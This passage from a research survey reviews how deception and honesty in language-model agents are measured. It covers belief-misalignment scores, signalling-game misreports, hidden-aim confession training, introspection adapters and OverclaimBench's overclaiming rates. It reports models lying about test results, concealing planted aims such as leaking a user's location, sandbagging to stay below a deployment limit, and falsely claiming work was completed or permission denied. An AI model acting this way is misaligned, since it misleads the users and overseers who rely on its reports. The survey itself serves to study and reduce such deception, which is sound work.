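Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried to measure the listener's beliefs directly. They had pairs of language models talk to each other, one as a speaker who knows certain facts and the other as a listener with no particular reason to be suspicious. There were four tasks:

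- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus.
- Two players divide up books, hats and balls, which each of them values differently.

In their mathematical model, the listener has a prior belief, which is a probability for each way the facts might be. After each message she updates it by Bayes' rule:

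b_new(s) ∝ π(a | s) × b_old(s)

Here s is a possible state of the facts, and π(a | s) is the probability the listener assigns to the speaker sending message a if s were true. She is naive in that she assumes any fact the speaker states is true with a fixed high probability. In the experiments, another language model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes.

Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the listener's total error, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent:

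(final error − initial error) / number of messages

In one conversation, a buyer first believes that a house has all five features under discussion, but it lacks two of them. The seller describes the house truthfully in three messages, and the buyer ends up right about all five. The error falls from 2 to 0, so the score is −2/3. A positive score would mean that the buyer's error had grown.

To compare this measure with four others, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in a total of 60 dialogues.

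| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's error | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | Any change in the listener's beliefs | 0.74 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that the judge calls false | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

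Sixty dialogues are too few to show that belief misalignment is better than deceptive regret. But measures of the listener's beliefs can detect misleading statements that aren't false. In an example conversation, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "responsive panel". The customer wrongly concludes that the laptop has one, but the deception count is zero.

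#### What the scores mean

Eight models averaged 0.41 for belief misalignment when nobody had told them to deceive. Abdulhai and colleagues had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so this doesn't mean that the models misled listeners 41% of the time. In the house task, the original scores ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer as wrong as before would score about 0.67. The average for this task was 0.42, so the typical buyer would have ended up better informed. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns, matches the average deception count rather than the belief misalignment score.

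The scores also changed unexpectedly with the instructions. In the house task, the eight models averaged 0.40 when told to lie to the buyer and 0.47 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models told to be honest may overcorrect. Alternatively, the score may partly measure something other than deception. In the game of dividing up objects, however, an instruction to deceive raised the scores of most models.

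Some of the noise may come from the model that estimates the listener's beliefs. In one conversation, a nutritionist's first message was only about protein, but the estimate of the patient's beliefs changed to match the patient's *preferences* exactly. By the end, the model estimated that the patient no longer believed exercise gives people energy, although the nutritionist had said it does. The model may have estimated what the patient wanted to do instead of what the patient believed.

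#### The effect of training

Companies usually train a language model to follow instructions before they release it. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after this training. In the house task, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.49 for the smaller model and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger one. In the nutrition task, it fell from 0.44 to 0.13 for the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the larger one. It also fell for both in the charity task. The training seems to have made the models more misleading as sellers, but not in general.

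Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller model on the house task with a reward for low belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-trained version, a reduction of 77.6%. The percentage depends on where the rescaling put zero, but the score was clearly lower. The trained seller also did worse at its task, with an average reward of 0.40 instead of 0.53.

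Sahbane and colleagues tested a cruder remedy, training the speaker as if its message could never affect the listener. This removed the weak defender's reason to hold its ground. But in a second game, where the speaker had to tell the listener a number, the speaker learned nothing because it could be useful only by influencing the listener. A method that checked each new strategy and rejected the deceptive ones produced an honest speaker in both games. The check covered every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

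### Three engineers hear the same report

Suppose that a test failed and the agent reports that all the tests passed. The engineer thinks the agent would say this with probability 0.95 if they had passed, and with probability 0.10 if they hadn't. If her probability that they passed was q before the report, Bayes' rule makes it

0.95q / (0.95q + 0.10(1 − q))

afterwards. Unlike the listeners in van Ditmarsch's logic, she can be partly convinced.

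| Overseer | Her probability that the tests passed, before | After the report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Informed, with a slight doubt | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Misinformed | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Measuring the change in belief can understate the harm the report did to the misinformed engineer. She was already 90% sure of the false claim, so her confidence had little room to rise. But the report may have stopped her from finding out the truth, which this measure would miss.

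The charity task contains a case of this. A donor starts out wrongly believing that the charity has already helped 100 children and has a team of 25 employees and volunteers. The charity worker avoids both subjects, and the donor still believes both claims at the end. The conversation scores 0.25, but these two false beliefs add nothing to the score. The score is positive because the donor supposedly acquired two other false beliefs, that the charity has high overheads and that it is *not* planning a community kitchen. Neither belief would help the charity, and the worker had talked about the kitchen throughout. Abdulhai and colleagues nonetheless present the score as evidence that their measure detects deception by omission.

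The misinformed engineer ends at 0.99, but she would have been at 0.90 even if the agent had stayed silent, so most of her error was there before it said anything. If the tester looks only at the final belief, she seems to be the person the agent misled most.

When the engineer is informed, both methods give low scores, because her probability rises by only 0.008, to 0.009. Yet if she is privately informed, the agent told her the same lie it would have told the uninformed engineer, so a tester would learn almost nothing from either number about what the agent will attempt when nobody is checking.

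### Lying and deception in economics

Economists often separate lying from deception completely. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a message with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes is false. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what the hearer thinks or what the speaker wants, and even an ironic remark usually counts as a lie.

A message is *deceptive*, in Sobel's sense, if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the hearer with more accurate beliefs. Formally, message m is deceptive if there is an alternative n such that

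μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ, with p less than 1.

Here μ(· | m) is the hearer's beliefs after message m, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth zero probability. The alternative n must leave the truth some probability. Sending m instead of n therefore mixes ρ into what she would otherwise have believed.

Sobel compares the false report with the other reports the agent could have made, not with what the engineer believed beforehand. Suppose the agent always reports either that all the tests passed or that one failed.

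| Overseer | Her probability that they passed, after an honest report | After the false report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Informed, with a slight doubt | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Misinformed | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

This corrects the result for the misinformed engineer, because an honest report would have made her doubt what she had heard. It also explains how the weak defender deceives the attacker without changing the attacker's probabilities, since a retreat would have revealed the truth.

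The informed engineer's figure is still tiny, and it would be zero if she were certain that a test had failed. Sobel says that someone who ignores a message can't be deceived by it. But Sobel also describes deception as depending on the *speaker's* model of how the hearer will respond. If the agent thinks the privately informed engineer is uninformed, it will expect the lie to make a difference of 0.85. A tester could calculate the figure twice, using the agent's model of the engineer to measure what it attempted and her real beliefs to measure what it achieved.

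A small change in belief can matter more than a large one. Sobel calls a message damaging if a different message would have led the hearer to a better decision. Suppose the engineer releases code only when she is at least 95% sure that the tests passed. The false report raises the uninformed engineer's belief from 0.50 to 0.90, which is too low for her to release the code. It raises the misinformed engineer's belief from 0.90 to 0.99, so she releases it.

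#### Penalties for lying and for deceiving

Sobel points out that lies need not deceive anyone. If every seller exaggerates and every buyer allows for it, the buyers end up with accurate beliefs. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) examines what happens when an organisation penalises lying and deception separately.

In their model, a sender such as a company manager wants investors to think that the company is worth a lot. The manager has to report in an imperfect language, such as a set of accounting rules that make some companies look better or worse than they are. The manager's payoff from a report r is

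P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ | s])².

P(r) is the investors' estimate of the company's value after they read the report. The manager's information is s, and the rules prescribe the figure s + x, where x is the distortion they introduce. E[θ | s] is the manager's estimate of the true value θ. The number c sets the penalty for lying (departing from the prescribed figure), and e sets the penalty for leaving investors with a wrong estimate.

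The table applies their formulas to a simple case in which the manager knows the company's value exactly. The value and the distortion x each have a variance of 1, and x averages zero.

| Lying penalty c | Deception penalty e | Average exaggeration | Investors' remaining uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 9.5 | 0.002 |

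A penalty for deception leaves investors much better informed, although the manager exaggerates more. A higher penalty for lying reduces the exaggeration but leaves investors less well informed, because the manager then passes on more of the distortion in the rules. The average exaggeration doesn't mislead investors, because they know how the manager reports and subtract it. Bertomeu and Cheynel favour a very high penalty for deception and a moderate one for lying, to get nearly all the information across at the lowest cost to the manager.

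A developer training an agent could similarly penalise statements that contradict the agent's beliefs, or penalise statements for their effect on what listeners believe, as Abdulhai and colleagues did. If she did only the second, she might get an agent whose reports are regularly false but whose usual readers know how to interpret them. A new engineer who took the reports literally would be misled. The model does not cover this case, because it assumes the receiver already knows the sender's habits.

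### Signalling games with language models

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tests whether models send false messages more often when those messages could be useful. The model secretly chooses A or B and then writes a message to another player, who chooses next. In the main version, the players have opposed interests, and the model wins if the other player misjudges its choice. The instructions do not mention deception.

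Taylor and Bergen ran each version 144 times on each of 18 models and counted the messages that misstated the model's choice. Every model sent some of these messages. The table shows how many models misreported significantly less often after each change to the game.

| Change to the game | Models that misreported less |
|---|---|
| Every outcome is worth zero points | 11 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
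| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |
| Both players can get their best result together | 4 of 18 |

The second row matters most because a message that arrives after the other player's choice can't influence it. More than half of the models seem to have responded to this difference. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests were generally more sensitive to the changes, with several correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. In two model families, the version trained to reason at length misreported much more in the main game than the ordinary version did.

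The result for shared interests is weaker. In that version, one choice was risky and the other safe. Models said they would take the risky option and then took the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. They may have been encouraging the other player to cooperate while protecting themselves.

Taylor and Bergen counted a misreport as deceptive if it would benefit the model when a trusting, rational player acted on it. They didn't measure what any listener came to believe, and a player who knew the models better might not be deceived. The highest rate of misreporting in the main game was about 50%, and a player who knows that a message is false half the time learns nothing from it.

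### Definitions without intention

Taylor and Bergen leave intention out of their definition because researchers don't agree on whether language models have any. They borrow the approach from biologists, who call an anglerfish's lure deceptive without supposing that the fish has a plan. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, do the same. They call a signal deceptive if three conditions hold:

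- The receiver's belief differs from the sender's.
- The receiver acts reasonably, given that belief.
- The action benefits the sender, or could.

To distinguish deception from a chance error that happens to be useful, they look at whether the false signal becomes more likely when it is more useful, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver does. A tester can check all three by experiment. If an agent falsely reports "All tests passed" only when it would lose a reward for a failure, that is useful to know regardless of the agent's internal processes.

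But a definition based purely on effects can classify honest statements as deceptive. The online post *Formalizing Deception* discusses a definition that ignores the speaker's motives. Under it, an innocent man who truthfully admits that he was the last person seen with a murder victim may count as deceptive, because the admission makes him look guilty. If he invents a convincing alibi instead, he may not count as deceptive, because the lie leads people to the right conclusion.

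This would be a serious problem in training. Suppose the code is sound, and the agent truthfully mentions that test 17 failed once before passing. The engineer wrongly concludes that the code is faulty. If the developer rewards the agent only for the accuracy of the engineer's final belief, the agent learns to leave that detail out. It could also learn to tell lies that lead the engineer to a true belief. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who falsely says a small house is big, which leads the buyer to conclude, correctly, that it has many bedrooms.

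Another objection concerns false signals that everyone has come to expect. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, also an online post, describes a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, the signal no longer makes them think that a mate is more likely than a predator, so it is unclear whether the predator is still deceiving them. According to the post, some writers accept that it isn't, to keep a tidy definition. That answer is open to Carson's objection about the notorious liar, because an agent would count as more honest once its overseer stopped believing it.

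Chen and colleagues' conditions avoid some of these problems because they refer to what the sender believes, but they still miss failed attempts to deceive. If the agent lies to an engineer who privately knows the truth, her belief about the tests matches the agent's, so the first condition is not met.

Ward's definition suggests that a tester can use an agent's behavior to test for an intention. She can guarantee the outcome that the lie might be meant to achieve, and see whether the agent still lies. Taylor and Bergen's late message comes close to this, since it fixes the other player's choice, though not necessarily at the one the model wants. The tester could tell the agent with the failed test that the code will be released whatever it reports. If the agent then reports the failure, it was probably lying to get the code released. If it still says that all the tests passed, it may have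 another aim, such as a good grade for finishing the task, and she would have to guarantee that as well.

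## Experiments on self-reports whose true answer the overseer already holds

When an agent tells an engineer that its only aim is to finish her task, she usually has nothing to check the statement against. A log can show whether the tests passed, but not what the agent is trying to achieve. To make sure they know the true answer, researchers give a model an aim, a fact or a habit, and then ask about it as if they didn't know.

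If a researcher privately knows the true answer and the model takes her for an ordinary user, its reply shows what it would tell someone who didn't know.

She can write the aim in the system prompt, where the model can read it throughout the conversation, or train it into the model's parameters, so that nothing in the conversation mentions it. Training is riskier because it may produce the behaviour without the belief. Cooney and colleagues suspect that the creators of many such models checked only for the behaviour.

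### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit to a hidden aim. Their training data contains two short conversations for each of 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them. They call this method self-report fine-tuning.

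They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a hidden aim in the system prompt and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, a tutoring agent had to send its student a suspicious link. In another, an agent planning a day trip had to share the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the agent whether it had hidden goals beyond helping the user.

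Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim. The trained model nearly always admitted to having one when it did, and falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time when it had none. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of hidden aims it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98.

Li and colleagues also asked the models what the aim was. They had divided each aim into three details, and a language model checked which of these the answers contained. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none. In a harder version, the system prompt also included an innocent cover story. The trained model used it in only 10% to 32% of interrogations, though on one of the four tasks it revealed much less of the real aim.

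Admitting the aim also meant disobeying the system prompt, so some of the new candour may be disobedience. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience is the main cause, but they recommend future tests in which an honest answer breaks no instruction.

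An admission in this experiment also reveals little about what the agent did, because Li and colleagues counted it as correct if the aim was in the system prompt, whether or not the agent had achieved it. The training did not make the agent less likely to carry out its hidden aim.

The trained model also did not need to know anything about itself. When Li and colleagues asked it about conversations that ordinary GPT-4.1 had conducted, it detected the hidden aims almost as well as in its own conversations, although it revealed fewer details. It could "confess" to another model's aim because the aim was written in the conversation. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will disclose something it can read, such as a line in an agent's log that records a failure.

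### When honesty spreads

The training worked much less well when Li and colleagues left out the part that taught the model to give wrong answers. In that version, the model learned to admit errors that someone else had put in the conversation, but afterwards it revealed no details of its hidden aim on any task. GPT-4.1 could already say with 99% accuracy whether such answers were true, so the training had almost nothing to correct. Training it only to give wrong answers reduced this accuracy to 72%, which suggests that the full method first makes the model less honest about its answers and then corrects this.

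Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also found that honesty training can carry over to new subjects. Three of their five test settings used models that they or others had trained to lie. The researchers knew what each of these models was hiding, so they could recognise an honest answer. The honesty training used unrelated material, so it did not train the models to be truthful about the facts they were hiding. Across all five settings, the average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%.

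Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that an overseer can be right and still make a model less honest, if the training contradicts what the model apparently believes. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained one copy of the model to say that these answers were false, most of its honesty about hidden aims disappeared. Most of the honesty came back when they trained another copy to say that the same answers were true.

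Suppose an agent misreads its log and believes that all the tests passed. The engineer knows that one failed. If she rewards the agent for reporting the failure without first showing it the failing line, she encourages an accurate report but also teaches the agent to say things it doesn't believe.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that, unlike Li and colleagues', doesn't need an answer key for every training example. After a model has given its main answer, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task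 can admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

During training, the grader has no label showing whether the model broke an instruction, so it judges the confession by how complete and well supported it looks. In the tests, the researchers know much more, because each test tries to provoke a particular kind of misbehaviour. A different grader then checks whether the confession admits to it.

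OpenAI tested whether a version of GPT-5 Thinking would confess to breaking instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all the test cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so how often it failed to confess after misbehaving depends on how often it misbehaved. The rate would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

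#### Why a weak grader might be enough

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. But once the model has cheated, it can show the grader exactly how. If the grader accepts that admission more than half of the time, confessing earns more reward on average than a denial that would fool the grader half of the time.

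One experiment used a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not the sentence had twelve words. The grader became worse at noticing failures. The same grader also scored the model's confessions about whether it had failed, yet these confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted almost all of its failures.

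This argument holds only if an agent can support a true admission more easily than it can get a false denial past the grader. That is plausible when the agent has disabled a test, because it can point to the line it changed. It is less plausible when the agent has an aim it hasn't acted on yet, because it would have no evidence to show and the grader might believe a denial just as readily.

#### Honesty or thoroughness

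GPT-5 Thinking was already good at confessing before the training, and when OpenAI's researchers examined its missed confessions, they found none that looked deliberate. The training may therefore have made its confessions more thorough but not more honest. Barak and colleagues' later results fit this explanation. The biggest change in a newer training run was that the model more often said it had failed an instruction, where it had previously said it was unsure. The word-counting experiment is better evidence of honesty, because the model learned to cheat during it. But the researchers didn't repeat it without confession training, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed.

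On one test in the newer run, the confessions seemed to get worse. The model had learned from the prompt that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the missed confessions, it admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these borderline cases. But the reason is the most important part for an overseer who wants to know what the model can do, because without it she could conclude that the model had found the questions difficult.

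Another hope is that a model will treat its confession as separate from its main answers and never lie in it, even if the main answers remain dishonest. Wang and colleagues marked off part of the model's output and trained the model to be honest there. The model still lied there about the same things, and training it to be more honest in general worked at least as well. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the confession from the main answer more firmly. It puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that researchers can add to a model, and switches the adapter off while the model writes its main answer, so the honesty training can't change how the model does its ordinary work.

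### Can a model report what it has learned?

A habit that comes from training isn't written in the conversation, so to report it truthfully, a model needs some way of finding out what it tends to do.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train many copies of a model, each with a different planted behaviour, such as playing down medical problems. Twenty-eight of the copies answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then train a single adapter that makes all the copies describe what they have learned. They test it on copies kept out of its training, and a language model scores each description for accuracy from 1 to 10. The adapter also works on models whose training was very different.

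An engineer could use such an adapter to find out what a model has learned. But the adapter changes the model, so the model's answers don't show whether it would have answered truthfully without the adapter.

#### Accuracy without access

A model can describe itself accurately by guessing. For example, a model that prefers cheap hotels may say so because most people prefer them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore counts a self-report as introspection only if it is both faithful and grounded. A report is faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the process it describes also causes the report.

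They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters with random preferences, which common sense couldn't predict. One character was Gregor Samsa, who was buying a washing machine. Each character gives a weight p_i, between −100 and 100, to each of five features, and prefers the option with the higher value of

U(x) = Σ p_i × (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i),

where x_i is the option's score on feature i, and min_i and max_i are the ends of that feature's range. Suppose only price and noise matter, with weights of −100 and −40. A machine a quarter of the way up the price range and three-quarters of the way up the noise range gets −25 − 30 = −55. One with these positions reversed gets −75 − 10 = −85, so Samsa should buy the first.

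The training data contained the choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. They also calculated the weights that best explained its choices. The table gives correlations at two stages in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.

| Stage of training | Choices and planted preferences | Self-reports and choices |
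|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing, and it gained that second ability without any training on self-reports. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately. In two of them, with four and eight billion parameters, reports correlated negatively with choices. Nothing in the training had rewarded false reports, though an engineer who saw that pattern might suspect deliberate lying.

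A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters also learned to report accurately, but without the long delay. In a single run, Atkinson and colleagues let the original model reason before answering, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout. The model may have been able to work out preferences that it couldn't state immediately, so a tester should ask both with and without reasoning before concluding that a model can't describe a habit.

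#### Looking for the cause of a report

To test for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

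A model processes text in a series of layers, and how accurately it reports its learned preferences seems to depend on which layers store them. The models that reported accurately depended on earlier layers when choosing. In a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't normally report its preferences, restricting the training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use it.

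The similarity scores distinguish groups of models better than individual models, because the two groups overlap and some accurate reporters had low scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that one of these might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unconnected with its choices. Its reports could become false as soon as its behaviour changed.

### False self-reports that are not lies

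Suppose the model at checkpoint 1,000 says that price matters most to Gregor Samsa, though its choices depend mainly on noise. If the part of the model that writes reports can't use the information about noise, the answer may not contradict anything the model believes, in which case it isn't a lie.

The model may be saying what buyers of washing machines usually care about, without believing anything about its own choices. Its answer would then be bullshit rather than an honest report of a belief, and only perfect introspection would rule this out. Or the model may have a false belief about itself, in which case its report is honest but inaccurate.

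| Why the self-report is false | What the model believes about its habit | Verdict | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is concealing the habit | That it has it | Lie, if it also meets the other conditions | A correct answer when it has no reason to mislead |
| It has misjudged itself | That it doesn't have it | Honest but inaccurate | The same wrong answer to many neutral questions |
| It is giving a plausible answer | Nothing either way | Neither a lie nor an honest report of a belief | Answers that change with the wording |

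A tester can check whether a model has access to its own habits by giving two copies opposite habits. Suppose one copy mainly avoids noise and the other mainly avoids high prices, but both say that price matters most. Their reports don't depend on their habits, so she shouldn't treat the first copy's false report as dishonest or the second copy's true report as evidence of introspection. She can still predict what each copy will do from its past choices.

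### False statements and general dishonesty

Some researchers argue that current models aren't dishonest the way people are. An agent may say it has finished a task when it hasn't, seem embarrassed when the user notices, and then do the same thing again. A person would be more likely to get defensive or try to cover it up.

In 2026, researchers tested whether training a model on false statements makes it more likely to deceive in general. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the writer's gender from each of 400 blog posts, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained some copies of the model on its correct answers and others on its wrong ones, including the reasoning in both cases. On 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, both kinds of training had the same effect on how often the model repeated the official line or avoided the question.

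A wrong guess isn't a lie, so the researchers also looked for persuasive wrong answers that the model seemed to have reason to disbelieve, and found 34. In 74% of these cases, a probe of the model's internal activity before the model began to reason could identify the author's real gender. Training on this kind of answer made the model somewhat more likely to repeat the official line, but no more likely to lie on MASK.

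Thirty-four examples are too few to show that training on lies is harmless, and other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. Still, the experiment makes it less safe to assume that a model that states falsehoods in one setting has a general disposition to deceive. An engineer who catches an agent in a false report about one test suite needs separate evidence to conclude that it also has a hidden aim.

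### Telling the model that the overseer knows

A researcher could keep the planted aim and the question the same and change only what the model is told about the overseer's knowledge, as with MASK's pressure prompts. No published study of self-reports seems to have done this, though a few experiments with other purposes come close.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, studied agents that took a forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they hadn't yet acted. The agents often went on to report that they couldn't act because permission had been denied. In some runs, a message from the user's side just before the report contained the true log of everything the agent had done. With the log, the rate of false reports fell only from 80% to 71%.

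Fayyazi and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents knew their reports were false. The false reports are also surprising if the agents wanted to be believed, because the user had apparently just sent them the evidence. The agents may have ignored what the user could see, or assumed that the log was attached automatically and nobody had read it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary what the agents were told about the user's knowledge.

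Li and colleagues unintentionally varied whether the interrogator already knew that the model had a hidden aim. Before asking what the aim was, they sometimes inserted an answer in which the model appeared to admit having one. Anyone reading the conversation would then know that an aim existed, though not what it was. Ordinary GPT-4.1 still revealed nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details without the inserted admission and up to 71% with it. Claude may have hidden less because the interrogator already knew that an aim existed. But models also tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said, which could produce the same result.

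A proper experiment would have to separate these causes. In one version, the researcher could tell the model that she has read the system prompt, without suggesting an answer or revealing what the prompt contains. In a second, she could say that she can't see the prompt. If the model confesses in the first version but not the second, its honesty depends on what it thinks she knows. A third version, in which she says that she will read the prompt later, would show whether the prospect of a check is enough to make the model confess. If the model gives the same false answer in all three, it may be following the order to keep the aim secret, or it may lack access to the answer. Lack of access is more likely for a habit learned in training than for an aim stated in the prompt.

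### From answers the overseer holds to answers nobody holds

No experiment can directly measure honesty on questions whose answers nobody will ever know, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that good results on checkable questions can't guarantee it. Experiments can still show whether honesty tends to generalize from questions that are easier to check to ones that are harder to check.

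Li and colleagues' results suggest that honesty learned on checkable facts can extend to things the overseer doesn't seem to know. After they trained GPT-4.1 on facts that any user could look up, it became more honest about confidential aims that its interrogator seemed unable to see. OpenAI's word-counting experiment comes closer to the real problem, because the grader that assigned rewards couldn't reliably tell whether the model had followed the instructions. The researchers needed a stronger evaluator to find out.

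In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own behaviour better than that of the model it was supposed to explain. This is another encouraging sign, because it means that training a model on slightly wrong answers doesn't always teach it to repeat them. The effect occurred only when the training explanations stayed close enough to what the trained model did.

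These results make it reasonable to expect some honesty to carry over when an agent can read the answer in its own context and can easily show that it is telling the truth. An unreported test failure meets both conditions, but an aim that arose in training may meet neither, because the agent may be unable to describe it and the grader may be unable to confirm an admission. The experiments with hidden aims in a system prompt give little reason to trust an agent when it denies having an aim that arose in training.

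If the overseer fills the gaps in her answer key with guesses, she may favour an agent that imitates her. She may also reward an agent for contradicting its beliefs, which Li and colleagues' results suggest could undo most of the gain in honesty on other subjects. She would probably do better to leave the questions she can't answer out of the training.

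## False reports of completed work, in tests and in use

A researcher can usually see an agent's actions in a log, even though its aims may leave no trace. If the agent reports that it read a file, she can check whether it opened the file. She can therefore count false reports of finished work without first planting a secret in the model. But the log doesn't show why a report is false, and the person who received the report may never have looked at the log.

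### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which an agent reviews a collection of files, writes a one-page brief and says how it chose what to cover. There are five tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
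- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next period of work (519 files)

Nobody breaks the agent's tools, tells it to lie or gives it anything to hide. The files in each task also fit within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models.

A program then searches everything the agent's tools returned for lines that occur in only one file. A file counts as opened if at least one such line from it appears, even if the line came from a search or was read by a subagent (a helper that does work for the main agent). A judge model receives the agent's report and a list of the files the agent did and didn't open. If the review was incomplete, the judge decides whether the report falsely claims full coverage, omits the gap or admits it. The researchers repeated this step eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the incomplete reviews.

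Twelve models produced 1,140 reviews, and the agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of them. It explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
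| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

For both Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5, about three-quarters of the incomplete reviews would have misled a reader about how much the agent had covered. But a tester who counted only explicit false claims would rank Grok-4.6 far ahead on honesty.

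Some of the false claims were extreme, such as when Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Others were half-truths. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents.

The user in these tasks doesn't know what the agent opened. She could find out by reading its log, but nothing in the prompt suggests that she will. Every run of a task used the same prompt, so the results don't show whether agents would have claimed less if the user had said she would check.

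The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm that someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew there was more to check.

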